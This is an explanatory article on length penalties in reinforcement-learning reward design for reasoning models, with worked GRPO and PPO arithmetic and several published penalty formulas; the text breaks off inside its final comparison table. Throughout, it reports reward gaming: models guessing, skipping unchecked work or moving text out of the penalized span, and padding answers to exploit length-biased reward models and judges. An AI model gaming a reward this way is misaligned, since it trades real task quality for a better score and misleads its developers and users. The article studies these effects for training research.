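# Length penalties in reward design: how training for short or long answers can miss efficiency

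## What a length penalty is and why developers use one

A length penalty is a term in a training reward that lowers the reward as a language model's output grows longer. Developers add it during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. They use the penalty to get good answers at lower cost. But length is only a proxy, an easily measured quantity that training rewards in place of what the designer wants. A model can shorten its output by dropping repetition, but it can also do so by guessing.

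### Tokens, reasoning and cost

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A model writes one token at a time, and each takes another round of computation, so an answer with twice as many tokens takes about twice as long to write, or somewhat more. Providers also usually charge by the token.

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 generate many tokens because they write a chain of thought before the final answer, in which they plan, try approaches and check results. This has brought large gains on hard problems in mathematics and programming. But according to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, some problems take 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer, which makes generating the answers a serious bottleneck in training. If one answer in a batch runs far longer than the others, most of the hardware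 may sit idle until it finishes.

The *Kimi k1.5* technical report (Kimi Team, 2025) explains why one developer used a length penalty. The model's responses grew much longer during reinforcement learning, and its performance improved along with them. The team still added a penalty because very long reasoning is expensive in both training and use, and because people often do not prefer an overthought answer.

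### One step of reinforcement learning

A training step begins with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The model samples several complete attempts, called rollouts, and a scoring procedure gives each one a reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) sets out the usual formal description, in which every token is a separate action. But when the reward depends only on the outcome, the scoring procedure gives a single number for the whole text, at the end.

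The reward can come from two sources. For some tasks, a program can check the result by comparing a final answer with the known solution or by running code against test cases. This correctness reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. For tasks with no such test, such as writing a helpful reply, developers train a second model on human judgements of which of two responses is better, and use its score as the reward. Lambert calls the signal from such a reward model "at best a proxy objective". It can also be biased, for example toward longer responses, and *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) lists this bias as one source of growing output.

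Checkers are also proxies, though tighter ones. *Kimi k1.5* found that some hard problems have answers that are easy to guess, so a rollout can earn full reward despite bad reasoning. It therefore excluded multiple-choice and true/false questions. It also had a model guess the answers to other questions without any reasoning, and removed a question if any of the first eight guesses was right.

Next comes the comparison. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the main algorithm for training reasoning models, the rollouts for one prompt form a group, and each receives an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it did than the rest:

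Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two rollouts in a group of four are right and two are wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The right rollouts therefore have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The update raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative advantage. An advantage of zero changes nothing. Other terms in the objective limit how far the model can move.

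### Why a correctness reward does not save tokens

Under this procedure, a correct answer earns the same reward at 50 tokens as at 2,000, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. If every rollout in a group is correct, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, even if one answer is forty times as long as another. In a mixed group, all the tokens of a correct rollout share one positive advantage, so a page of rechecking after the solution gets the same advantage as the line that solved the problem.

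Without a length term in the reward, a model's answers can get longer or shorter during training. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model this way, using a method closely related to GRPO. Its average output rose from 1,683 to 1,921 tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but fell from 4,662 to 4,166 on the harder problems of MATH-500. Accuracy improved on both.

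NYU Shanghai's *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* describes a DeepSeek model that, when asked what 1 + 1 equals, went on to consider Boolean algebra, where the answer might be 1, and then kept going. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) at Beihang University and ByteDance measured more systematically how much of a response comes after the correct answer. They gave the MATH-500 problems to three open models of between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, split each response into steps at the line breaks, and found the step in which the correct answer first appeared. The ratio of the first correct step is that step's position divided by the total number of steps. A ratio of 1 means that the model stopped as soon as it had the answer, and 0.5 means that half of the steps came later.

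All three models kept writing after reaching the answer in more than half of their correct responses. According to the project page by Huang and colleagues, the share was above 80%, with an average ratio of about 0.6, meaning that roughly two fifths of the steps came after the solution. In one response, the model had the answer after 500 tokens and then wrote 452 more, mostly double-checking. The more heavily trained and more capable models did no better on this measure than the weakest one.

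These figures somewhat overstate the waste. The researchers had the answer key, but a model can first reach the correct number as a guess, and the steps that confirm it are then useful even if they don't change the answer. The ratio also covers only responses that ended up correct, and it counts steps, which vary in length. A LessWrong post, *the termination circuit how reasoning models stop thinking*, applies a stricter test to GSM8K problems. It finds the earliest point at which a model, if made to answer immediately, gives the right answer and would keep giving it at every later point. The median was about 30% of the way through the chain of thought. When the author paired questions with reasoning from unrelated problems as a control, accuracy collapsed, so the models had not known the answers from the start. Both measures suggest that much of the reasoning on fairly easy mathematics comes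 after the model has reached the right answer, but they give little evidence about hard problems, where a model may need its checks.

Huang and colleagues also collect earlier results on length and accuracy. One result covers problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. In 72% of cases, the longer response was more likely to be wrong. A model whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to keep writing, and stopping it sooner would not correct the error, so this result does not show that cutting length would raise accuracy.

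### Efficiency and brevity

Efficiency is the quality of an answer relative to the resources used to produce it, whereas brevity is just how short it is. Shortening an answer makes it more efficient only if the removed text was unnecessary.

Peng and colleagues provide a case of the second kind. When they trained the same small model using GRPO with a plain linear length penalty, its average output on GSM8K fell from 1,683 tokens to 421, and its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. The run with no length term reached 85.1%, nine points higher than the run with the penalty, though the two runs also differed slightly in training method.

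One common measure of efficiency, which Huang and colleagues call token efficiency, is accuracy divided by average length. On that measure the penalised model improved almost fourfold. But it also got about 24 questions in every hundred wrong where the original got 19, and for anyone relying on the answers, the extra mistakes could easily outweigh the saving in length. Dividing accuracy by length sets how many saved tokens make up for a mistake, even though nobody chose that trade-off. A useful measure of efficiency should also account for how much harm a wrong answer does.

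### The simplest penalty and three ways to satisfy it

The most direct way to put length into the reward is to subtract it:

reward = correctness − coefficient × length

Lee and colleagues test a version in which the coefficient is 0.3 and length is measured as a fraction of the maximum allowed, so a response at the limit loses 0.3. The table applies this penalty to the earlier group of four, with made-up lengths and a limit of 4,000 tokens.

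| Rollout | Tokens | Correctness reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 400 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.97 | +1.09 |
| Right, long | 2,000 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.85 | +0.87 |
| Wrong, short | 400 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.03 | −0.74 |
| Wrong, long | 4,000 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.30 | −1.23 |

In the first two rows, training now favours the shorter of two correct answers, as the designer intended. The last two rows show a side effect, which is that training now discourages a short wrong answer less than a long one.

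A model can score well under this formula by removing redundant text, as developers intend. Evidence suggests that much of this text can be removed without harm. Huang and colleagues replaced two of the eight rollouts in each group with ones from a search procedure that finds short reasoning to which the model assigns high probability. After training on these mixed groups, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 rose from 91.6% to 93.0%, while its responses shrank from 3,871 tokens to 2,141. They used no length penalty, so the result shows that the responses contained text that could be removed, but not whether a penalty would lead the model to remove it.

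The model can also attempt less. It may guess, stop before finishing the working, or skip parts of a task that the checker does not examine, such as an unusual input that none of the test cases cover. Suppose that full working on a hard problem takes all 4,000 tokens and succeeds 20% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.20 − 0.30, or −0.10. A 400-token guess that succeeds 2% of the time has an expected reward of 0.02 − 0.03, or −0.01. The guess scores better, although it is right a tenth as often. In general, with this coefficient, full working has a higher expected reward than a guess only if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.3 times the extra length, as a fraction of the limit. It does so by a wide margin on easy problems but may not on hard ones. Lee and colleagues describe the extreme outcome, in which training under some length penalties goes well at first and then degenerates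 until the outputs are too short to reason in.

A third way is to move text to where the penalty does not count it. In the formula that Lee and colleagues use, length means the tokens in the chain of thought, so working written out in the final answer is not penalized. The penalty in *Kimi k1.5* counts the reasoning and the answer together, which closes that gap. Models do seem able to shift text between the two. *The Evolution of Thought* (2025) reports that, up to a point, the final answer becomes more concise as the thinking before it gets longer. That finding does not come from training under a penalty, but the reverse could also happen, with the answer getting longer as the reasoning gets shorter. The measured length would then fall while the user still paid for about as many tokens.

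## How training comes to reward long answers

Training itself produces much of the length that developers penalise. It can favour long answers through the score, when a long answer earns more reward than an equally good short one, or through the update, when the scores are fair but the algorithm weights long and short answers unevenly. Reward models that favour long text bias the score, and so do rewards that designers deliberately tie to length. GRPO's division by length biases the update, as does a similar averaging in an older algorithm called PPO. A developer needs to know which bias is present, because fixing one does not fix the other.

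### Reward models that favour long answers

If the preferred responses in a reward model's training pairs tend to be longer, the model can predict many of the preferences from length alone. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this affected the chat training of the time. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to open questions), Stack (technical questions from Stack Exchange) and RLCD (conversations).

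Researchers measured how much of the rise in reward came from length by sorting outputs into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing scores before and after training within each bin. Better writing would raise scores even among outputs of similar length. They also trained models with a formula in place of the reward model. The formula depended only on length and peaked at a chosen target. Language models standing in for human raters then compared each trained model's outputs with those of its starting point, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

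| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with reward model | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Length seems to account for less of the gain on Stack, but the starting answers there were already close to the length limit. On all three datasets, a reward that ignored content did about as well as one learned from preferences.

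The raters were themselves language models and might have favored long answers for their length alone. To test this, the researchers drew eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length alone won 56% with an average of 118 tokens. So training for length had improved something besides length, perhaps by making answers more descriptive. Even so, the reward models added almost nothing to what training on length alone achieved.

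These reward models depended heavily on length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT pairs by length, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. A length penalty during training can offset a reward model's bias toward length, but it cannot make the reward model better at judging quality. When they added one, the reward did not rise at all on WebGPT and Stack, and on RLCD the penalised model lost to the unpenalised one in 56% of comparisons.

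### The same bias in model judges

Developers also use language models to compare finished systems. In AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be either concise or detailed. Its win rate against its ordinary answers was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

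Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

chance of winning = logistic(model + length difference + instruction difficulty)

The length term levels off for large differences, since the hundredth extra sentence matters less than the first. Recalculating the win rate with the fitted length term set to zero estimates how the judge would have chosen between answers of equal length. After this correction, the same two instructions moved the baseline model's win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The models that dropped furthest in the ranking were open ones trained on human preferences, as one would expect if their training had exploited the judge's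 bias.

A developer could exploit the correction itself by cutting off the answers that a model was doing badly on. The regression would then attribute the losses to the answers being short. Dubois and colleagues limited the size of the length term to prevent this.

Newer judges vary in whether they favour padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measures whether a judge prefers an answer after someone has padded it with filler, on a scale where zero means no preference. Three judges favoured the padded answers, at +0.40, +0.44 and +0.24, and a Claude model slightly disfavoured them, at −0.12. All four could nearly always tell a complete answer from a truncated one, so the three that favoured padding also rewarded completeness.

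### What current reward models do

Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. Each problem had a wrong answer, a right answer of similar length (about 170 words), and a padded version of the right answer (about 480 words). Padding should not change how often a reward model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. An older model built on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the right answer was concise, but picked it at a high rate when it was padded. Several newer models chose the right answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the resulting models sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy right one.

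Training against a recent reward model can still make answers much longer. In a chat experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, GRPO training increased Qwen3-8B's average response on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and raised its score from 77.2 to 90.6. Adding a length term to the reward produced a score of 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the higher score did not require longer answers. Without the length term, the smaller Qwen3-4B's answers on AlpacaEval grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

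The reward model in that experiment, from the Skywork family, was also one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested, but they single out only the DeBERTa model as favouring padded answers. The two results are compatible because their test padded fixed solutions to school problems, whereas a model in training can try many kinds of extra text on open requests and keep whatever raises the score. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can establish that a correction has worked, so one also has to train a model against the corrected score and look at what it writes. They also found that penalising length can make a model overconfident.

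### How GRPO goes easy on long wrong answers

Reasoning models trained with a plain correctness reward have grown more verbose, even though that reward has no length bias. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of this growth in response length comes from the arithmetic of GRPO. Many researchers had taken the steady growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses as a sign that it was learning to reflect.

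GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, but it then averages over the rollout's tokens. The weight on each token is therefore:

weight per token = advantage of the rollout / number of tokens in the rollout

Suppose two answers to the same question are both wrong, one with 100 tokens and one with 1,000, and each has an advantage of −1. Dividing by length gives each token of the short answer a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long one −0.001. Training therefore discourages the long answer's tokens only a tenth as strongly, even though both answers are equally wrong. Over many updates, short wrong answers decline faster than long ones. Among right answers, the short ones get stronger encouragement per token.

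| Rollout | Advantage | Weight per token, divided by own length | Weight per token, divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

The last column shows the remedy, which Liu and colleagues call Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum length allowed, instead of the rollout's own length. It also no longer divides by the spread of the group's rewards. DAPO, another variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which also gives equal weight to tokens in long and short rollouts.

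The researchers compared the two methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 or 0. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the rise in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

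They found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they inspected, although the published PPO formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and dividing by it does no harm.

### How large the effect is

Right and wrong answers bias length in opposite directions, so the effects partly cancel. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that the effect on GRPO is modest because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that works with the probability of a whole response. The bias should shorten output when most of the model's answers are right and lengthen it when most are wrong.

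The observed lengths fit this account. When *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model with GRPO's averaging, wrong answers were longer than right ones. But hard questions produce both more reasoning and more mistakes, so one would expect some gap under any training rule. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) made a more informative comparison by using a simpler fine-tuning method to train one model on right answers only and another on both right and wrong ones. The second model produced longer outputs. This suggests that wrong answers contribute to the growth in length, but it does not show that they do so through GRPO's averaging.

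Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that a long answer has a smaller weight on each token but also more tokens. In the example, 1,000 tokens at −0.001 and 100 tokens at −0.01 both add up to −1. In their explanation, when an answer is wrong, training lowers the probability of every token in it, including the special token that ends the response. The next time the model reaches that point, it is more likely to continue.

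This effect would persist after the switch to Dr. GRPO, since a wrong answer still has a negative advantage. It might explain some of the growth in length that remained in the Dr. GRPO run, but so might longer reasoning that was useful. The two mechanisms can operate together, and no experiment here separates them. The switch takes little effort, and *What Broke & Why*, a practitioners' guide from November 2026, still recommends Dr. GRPO for models whose answers keep getting longer without becoming more accurate.

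### PPO and the loss on wrong answers

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict, at each token, the reward that the answer will eventually receive, rather than comparing rollouts within a group. The true reward arrives at the last token. Let R be the true reward minus the last prediction, which is negative for a wrong answer. PPO passes R back through the text, multiplying it at each step by a factor λ (lambda), typically 0.95. The last token gets R, the one before it 0.95R, the one before that about 0.90R, and so on.

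For any answer of more than about a hundred tokens, these amounts add up to nearly the same total, R/(1 − λ), or 20R. Fatemi and colleagues then average over the T tokens of the answer, as PPO implementations do, and obtain:

average loss ≈ −R / (T × (1 − λ))

If the reward R is −1, a wrong answer of 100 tokens has an average loss of about 0.2, and one of 1,000 tokens has an average loss of about 0.02. Training reduces loss, so according to this derivation, PPO favours long answers when the model is wrong. When the model is right, R is positive and the loss is negative, so a short answer has the lower loss. The derivation assumes that the network's predictions change little from one token to the next.

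The test used four olympiad problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model never solved, so every rollout received the same reward of −0.5. The loss fell as the responses grew longer. Because the model never found a right answer, rewards for correct answers cannot explain the extra length. The link between length and loss is weaker evidence, because the formula makes the loss fall whenever the length T rises, whatever the cause. An update also changes the probabilities of tokens already written and does not search for the length with the lowest loss.

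According to the formula, the preference for length disappears when λ is 1, because every token then receives the full R. But in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models with PPO at λ = 1 and a plain correctness reward, and both models' reasoning grew until it reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens, after which accuracy dropped. So PPO can also lengthen answers in ways other than the mechanism Fatemi and colleagues describe. Those runs used one of the five implementations that divide by response length, so the bias Liu and colleagues found may have contributed.

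GRPO behaved differently on unsolvable problems. When all rollouts in a group fail, every advantage is zero, so only the term that keeps the model close to its starting point still affects training. On four olympiad problems, the same DeepSeek model's outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens.

If failure lengthens answers, training on problems the model can sometimes solve should shorten them. Fatemi and colleagues trained the model further with PPO on only eight such problems, with no length penalty. Its average response on MATH-500 shrank from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. On a set of science and engineering questions, its responses became two thirds shorter and its accuracy rose from 40.6% to 53.1%. The choice of training problems can therefore change length about as much as an explicit penalty.

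### Paying for length on purpose

Some designers reward length because they want a model to think for longer when it is failing. After the runs that hit the limit, Yeo and colleagues designed a reward to keep growth under control. A right answer always earns more than a wrong one, a short right answer earns more than a long right one, and a long wrong answer loses less than a short wrong one. Between its value at zero length and its value at the maximum, the reward follows half a cosine wave:

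reward = end value + ½ × (start value − end value) × (1 + cos(π × length / maximum length))

As a response gets longer, the reward for a right answer falls from +2 to +1, and the reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0. A response that reaches the maximum length gets −10 if it is wrong. The table shows three points on these curves. Its last column gives the chance of being right at which stopping to answer has an expected reward of zero.

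| Share of maximum length | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Break-even chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.85 | −8.54 | 82% |
| 50% | 1.50 | −5.00 | 77% |
| 75% | 1.15 | −1.46 | 56% |

Under the cosine reward, a model gains by answering early only if it is very likely to be right, and the confidence it needs falls as the response gets longer. Yeo and colleagues describe this as trained risk aversion. In their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the cosine reward made length and accuracy more stable during training and improved results on other tests. When they instead rewarded correct answers more for being longer, response length grew sharply and the model often failed to finish in time.

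On questions that the model cannot solve, the cosine reward uses length as a proxy for exploration, so it rewards added text whatever that text contains. The table shows that going from a quarter of the maximum length to three quarters raises the reward by 7 points. With enough training, the model began to fill its reasoning on hard questions with repetition. It also explored less, as measured by how often it used the word "alternatively", which the researchers counted as a sign that it was trying another approach.

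The researchers added a second penalty for repetition, which subtracts 0.05 for each token in any run of 40 tokens that has already appeared in the response. The reasoning became shorter and benchmark results improved. The model scored 55.7% on MATH-500 when the penalty counted equally against all earlier tokens, and 58.0% when it faded with distance from the repeat. The cosine reward pushed models to write more when they did worse on their training questions, and those models needed a stronger repetition penalty. A check for exact repeats would also miss a point restated in new words.

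### When the answer grows and the reasoning does not

A reward can also lengthen the wrong part of a response. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 base models on a mixture of mathematics, science and everyday requests, hoping that the habit of thinking before answering would carry over from mathematics to ordinary conversation. A checker scored the mathematics and science answers, and a reward model scored the responses to everyday requests from −5 to 5.

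Without a length penalty, final answers to everyday requests grew rapidly during training, while the thinking before them stayed about the same length. GRPO's division by response length cannot be the cause, because training already used DAPO's version instead. The likely cause is the score, which comes from a reward model that favours long answers.

The penalty applies only to everyday requests and has two parts. The first starts when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the thinking and reaches its maximum at a difference of 2,048 tokens. The second penalizes answers of more than 1,024 tokens. With both in place, thinking and answers grew together, and the answers ended up shorter than before. However, a model can reduce the first part of the penalty by lengthening its thinking as well as by shortening its answer, so this part in effect rewards longer thinking. The comparison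 covers only lengths, so it doesn't show whether the added thinking made the answers better.

The mathematics problems also helped limit length. When Zeng and colleagues trained on everyday requests alone, with the penalty still in place, both thinking and answers began to grow rapidly after about 50 steps, and the team stopped the run at around step 150.

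## Formulas that turn a token count into a penalty

An absolute penalty uses a fixed length as its reference. For example, part of the penalty that Zeng and colleagues used for everyday requests starts at 1,024 tokens. A relative penalty compares each answer's length with the lengths of the model's other attempts at the same prompt. A designer has to choose between the two and decide whether to penalize wrong answers for their length.

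One example shows how the best-known formulas differ. A model makes four attempts at a mathematics problem. The two correct attempts use 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, and the two wrong ones use 1,000 and 8,000.

### Kimi k1.5: a place between the shortest and the longest

*Kimi k1.5* places each rollout on a scale that runs from the shortest in the group to the longest:

length score = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

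The shortest rollout scores +0.5, the longest −0.5, and one halfway between them in length scores 0. Correct answers receive this score unchanged. For wrong answers, any positive score becomes 0, so being short earns them nothing, but being long can still lower their reward. The team multiplied the score by an unpublished weight and added it to the correctness reward of 1 or 0.

In the example, the scale runs from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The shorter correct answer scores 0.5 − 1,000/7,000, or 0.36, and the longer one scores −0.21. The short incorrect answer scores 0, and the long one scores −0.5.

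The lengths of wrong rollouts help set the scale, so they affect the scores of the right ones. If the long failure had run to 16,000 tokens instead of 8,000, the 6,000-token right answer would have scored +0.17 instead of −0.21. When all four attempts at a problem are wrong, their correctness rewards are equal and their total rewards differ only because of length, so training favours the shorter failures.

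In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied this formula from the start of training on logic puzzles. The model's outputs quickly became very short, and its accuracy became unstable or fell. The Kimi team had noticed that the penalty could slow early training, so they trained without it at first. When Yuan and colleagues did the same, adding the penalty only once the model could solve the puzzles, the final model's responses averaged 763 tokens, compared with 2,632 without the penalty, and its average accuracy was 82% rather than 79%.

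### Arora and Zanette: standardised length among right answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, also compare rollouts within a group, but only the right ones:

reward = correctness × (1 − α × σ(z)), where z = (length − mean length) / standard deviation of length

The mean and standard deviation are computed from the lengths of the right answers to that prompt, so z measures how long an answer is relative to them. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z to a value between 0 and 1. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty, and Arora and Zanette tried values from 0.05 to 0.4. A right answer earns a reward between 1 − α and 1, and a wrong answer earns 0 at any length.

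The two correct answers in the example have a mean length of 4,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 2,000, so z is −1 for the shorter and +1 for the longer. The sigmoid of z is 0.27 for the shorter and 0.73 for the longer. With α at 0.2, the shorter answer gets a reward of 0.95 and the longer gets 0.85.

This is a correct-only penalty, meaning it applies only to rollouts that succeeded. If every rollout in a group fails, every reward is 0, so short failures score no better than long ones. The 8,000-token failure also gets no length penalty, even though it is the longest rollout in its group.

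Standardising adapts the penalty to the problem, since 6,000 tokens may be long for one question and short for another. But it ignores how much the lengths differ. When a group contains exactly two right answers, their lengths are always one standard deviation above and below the mean, so answers of 2,000 and 2,010 tokens would also earn 0.95 and 0.85. The sigmoid flattens at both ends, so an extremely long answer doesn't lose much more than a moderately long one. A LessWrong post, *side effects of length penalty in rl*, uses the same formula to train the small model Qwen3-4B on mathematics.

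### L1: a target in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They added an instruction to each training problem to think for a certain number of tokens, drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward depends on being right and on hitting that number:

reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |target length − length|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so an answer 1,000 tokens too short loses 0.3, the same as one 1,000 tokens too long. With a target of 4,000 tokens, both right answers in the example miss by 2,000 and score 0.40. The formula rewards matching the requested length rather than being brief. If the user asks for 4,000 tokens when 500 would have been enough, the model scores higher by padding its answer to 4,000. A miss of more than 3,333 tokens subtracts more than the whole correctness reward, so a right answer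 that far from the target scores below a wrong answer that hits it exactly.

A second version treats the target as a maximum:

reward = correctness × clip(0.0003 × (target length − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. The calculations here assume that this version uses 0.0003, the value Aggarwal and Welleck give for the exact version. A right answer earns 0.5 if it is exactly the target length, 1 if it is at least 1,667 tokens shorter, and 0 if it is at least 1,667 tokens longer. In the example, the 2,000-token right answer earns 1 and the 6,000-token one earns 0, the same as the two wrong answers.

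The pressure to shorten therefore continues until an answer is 1,667 tokens under the stated limit. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, no answer can be that far under, so the pressure never stops.

Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on the exact version for 700 steps, then on the maximum version for another 120. They capped rollouts at about 4,000 tokens, so the two longest attempts in the example could not have occurred in their training. On mathematics, the exact model's average length was within about 3% of the requested length. On other subjects the error was 20% to 40%. The biggest errors came at high budgets on general-knowledge questions, which suggests that most of the error came from the model writing less than a large budget allowed when a question needed little reasoning. The exact model scored about 1% below the same starting model trained under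 the same cap with no length target, and the maximum model matched that baseline.

### DAPO: a slope before the cut-off

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, uses a length penalty mainly to keep training stable. During training, the system cuts off any rollout that reaches a maximum length. A cut-off rollout usually has no final answer and counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound and nearly finished, which gives the model a misleading signal about that reasoning.

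DAPO's "soft overlong punishment" puts a slope in front of the cut-off. It has three parts:

| Length of the rollout | Length term |
|---|---|
| Up to (maximum − buffer) | 0 |
| Within the buffer | (maximum − buffer − length) / buffer |
| Beyond the maximum | −1 |

The developers set the maximum at 20,480 tokens and the buffer at 4,096, so responses of up to 16,384 tokens receive no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty grows steadily and reaches −1 at the maximum. They added this penalty to a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

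At those settings, none of the four rollouts in the example is penalized. If the maximum were 8,000 tokens and the buffer 4,000, the correct 6,000-token rollout would lose 0.5 points, for a total reward of 0.5, and the failed 8,000-token rollout would lose 1 point, for a total of −2.

The developers added their techniques one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Excluding cut-off rollouts from the update raised the score from 30% to 36%. Another change brought it to 38%, and the soft punishment then raised it to 41%. The order of the additions may affect how much each appears to contribute.

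*VL Norm* (2025) found no such benefit on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with a 3-billion-parameter model and a buffer of 2,048 tokens. Soft punishment produced the shortest responses, which limited exploration and performance. Leaving out the cut-off rollouts produced the longest responses, probably because exceeding the limit then carried no penalty. The paper used these experiments to support a rival method, but they suggest that even a penalty on only the last stretch of a response can hurt a model's performance when the limit is tight.

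### LASER: a bonus for finishing under the line

The cut-off can serve as a length penalty if the developer sets it low enough. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, call this truncation the simplest length penalty. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, tried it on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose responses averaged 10,177 tokens across four mathematics benchmarks. Training with a limit of 8,192 tokens reduced that average to 2,915, while accuracy fell only from 56.9% to 55.3%. But on AIME 2024, the hardest of the four, accuracy fell from 28.9% to 24.8% with that limit and to 19.2% with a limit of 4,096. More than 45% of rollouts hit the 8,192-token limit early in training, and under truncation a right answer that runs past the limit gets the same score as a wrong one.

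Their alternative, LASER (for Length-bAsed StEp Reward), leaves the cut-off far away, at 16,384 tokens, and pays a bonus to right answers that finish within a shorter target:

reward = base reward + 0.5 if the answer is right and no longer than the target

The base reward is +1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer and −1 for a response in an invalid format. With a target of 4,000 tokens, the shorter right answer in the example gets 1.5, the longer right answer gets 1, and both wrong answers get −0.5.

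A step function gives the same bonus to every right answer under the limit, so one of 3,900 tokens earns as much as one of 400. The bonus affects length only when a group has right answers both under and over the limit. If a problem is so hard that every right answer runs over, none of them gets the bonus and training doesn't favor the shorter ones. The model trained with a target of 2,048 tokens still averaged 4,815 on AIME, compared with 1,913 on the easier MATH-500 problems.

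### The rewards side by side

The table gives the rewards for the four rollouts. It uses a weight of 1 for Kimi k1.5, an α of 0.2 for Arora and Zanette, and a limit or target of 4,000 tokens for truncation, L1 and LASER. The rewards are not comparable between rows because the correctness rewards differ. The last column therefore shows how much reward the longer right answer loses, as a share of the gap between the short right answer and the short wrong one.

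| Formula | Right, 2,000 | Right, 6,000 | Wrong, 1,000 | Wrong, 8,000 | Relative cost of the longer right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.36 | 0.79 | 0 | −0.50 | 42% |
| Arora and Zanette | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
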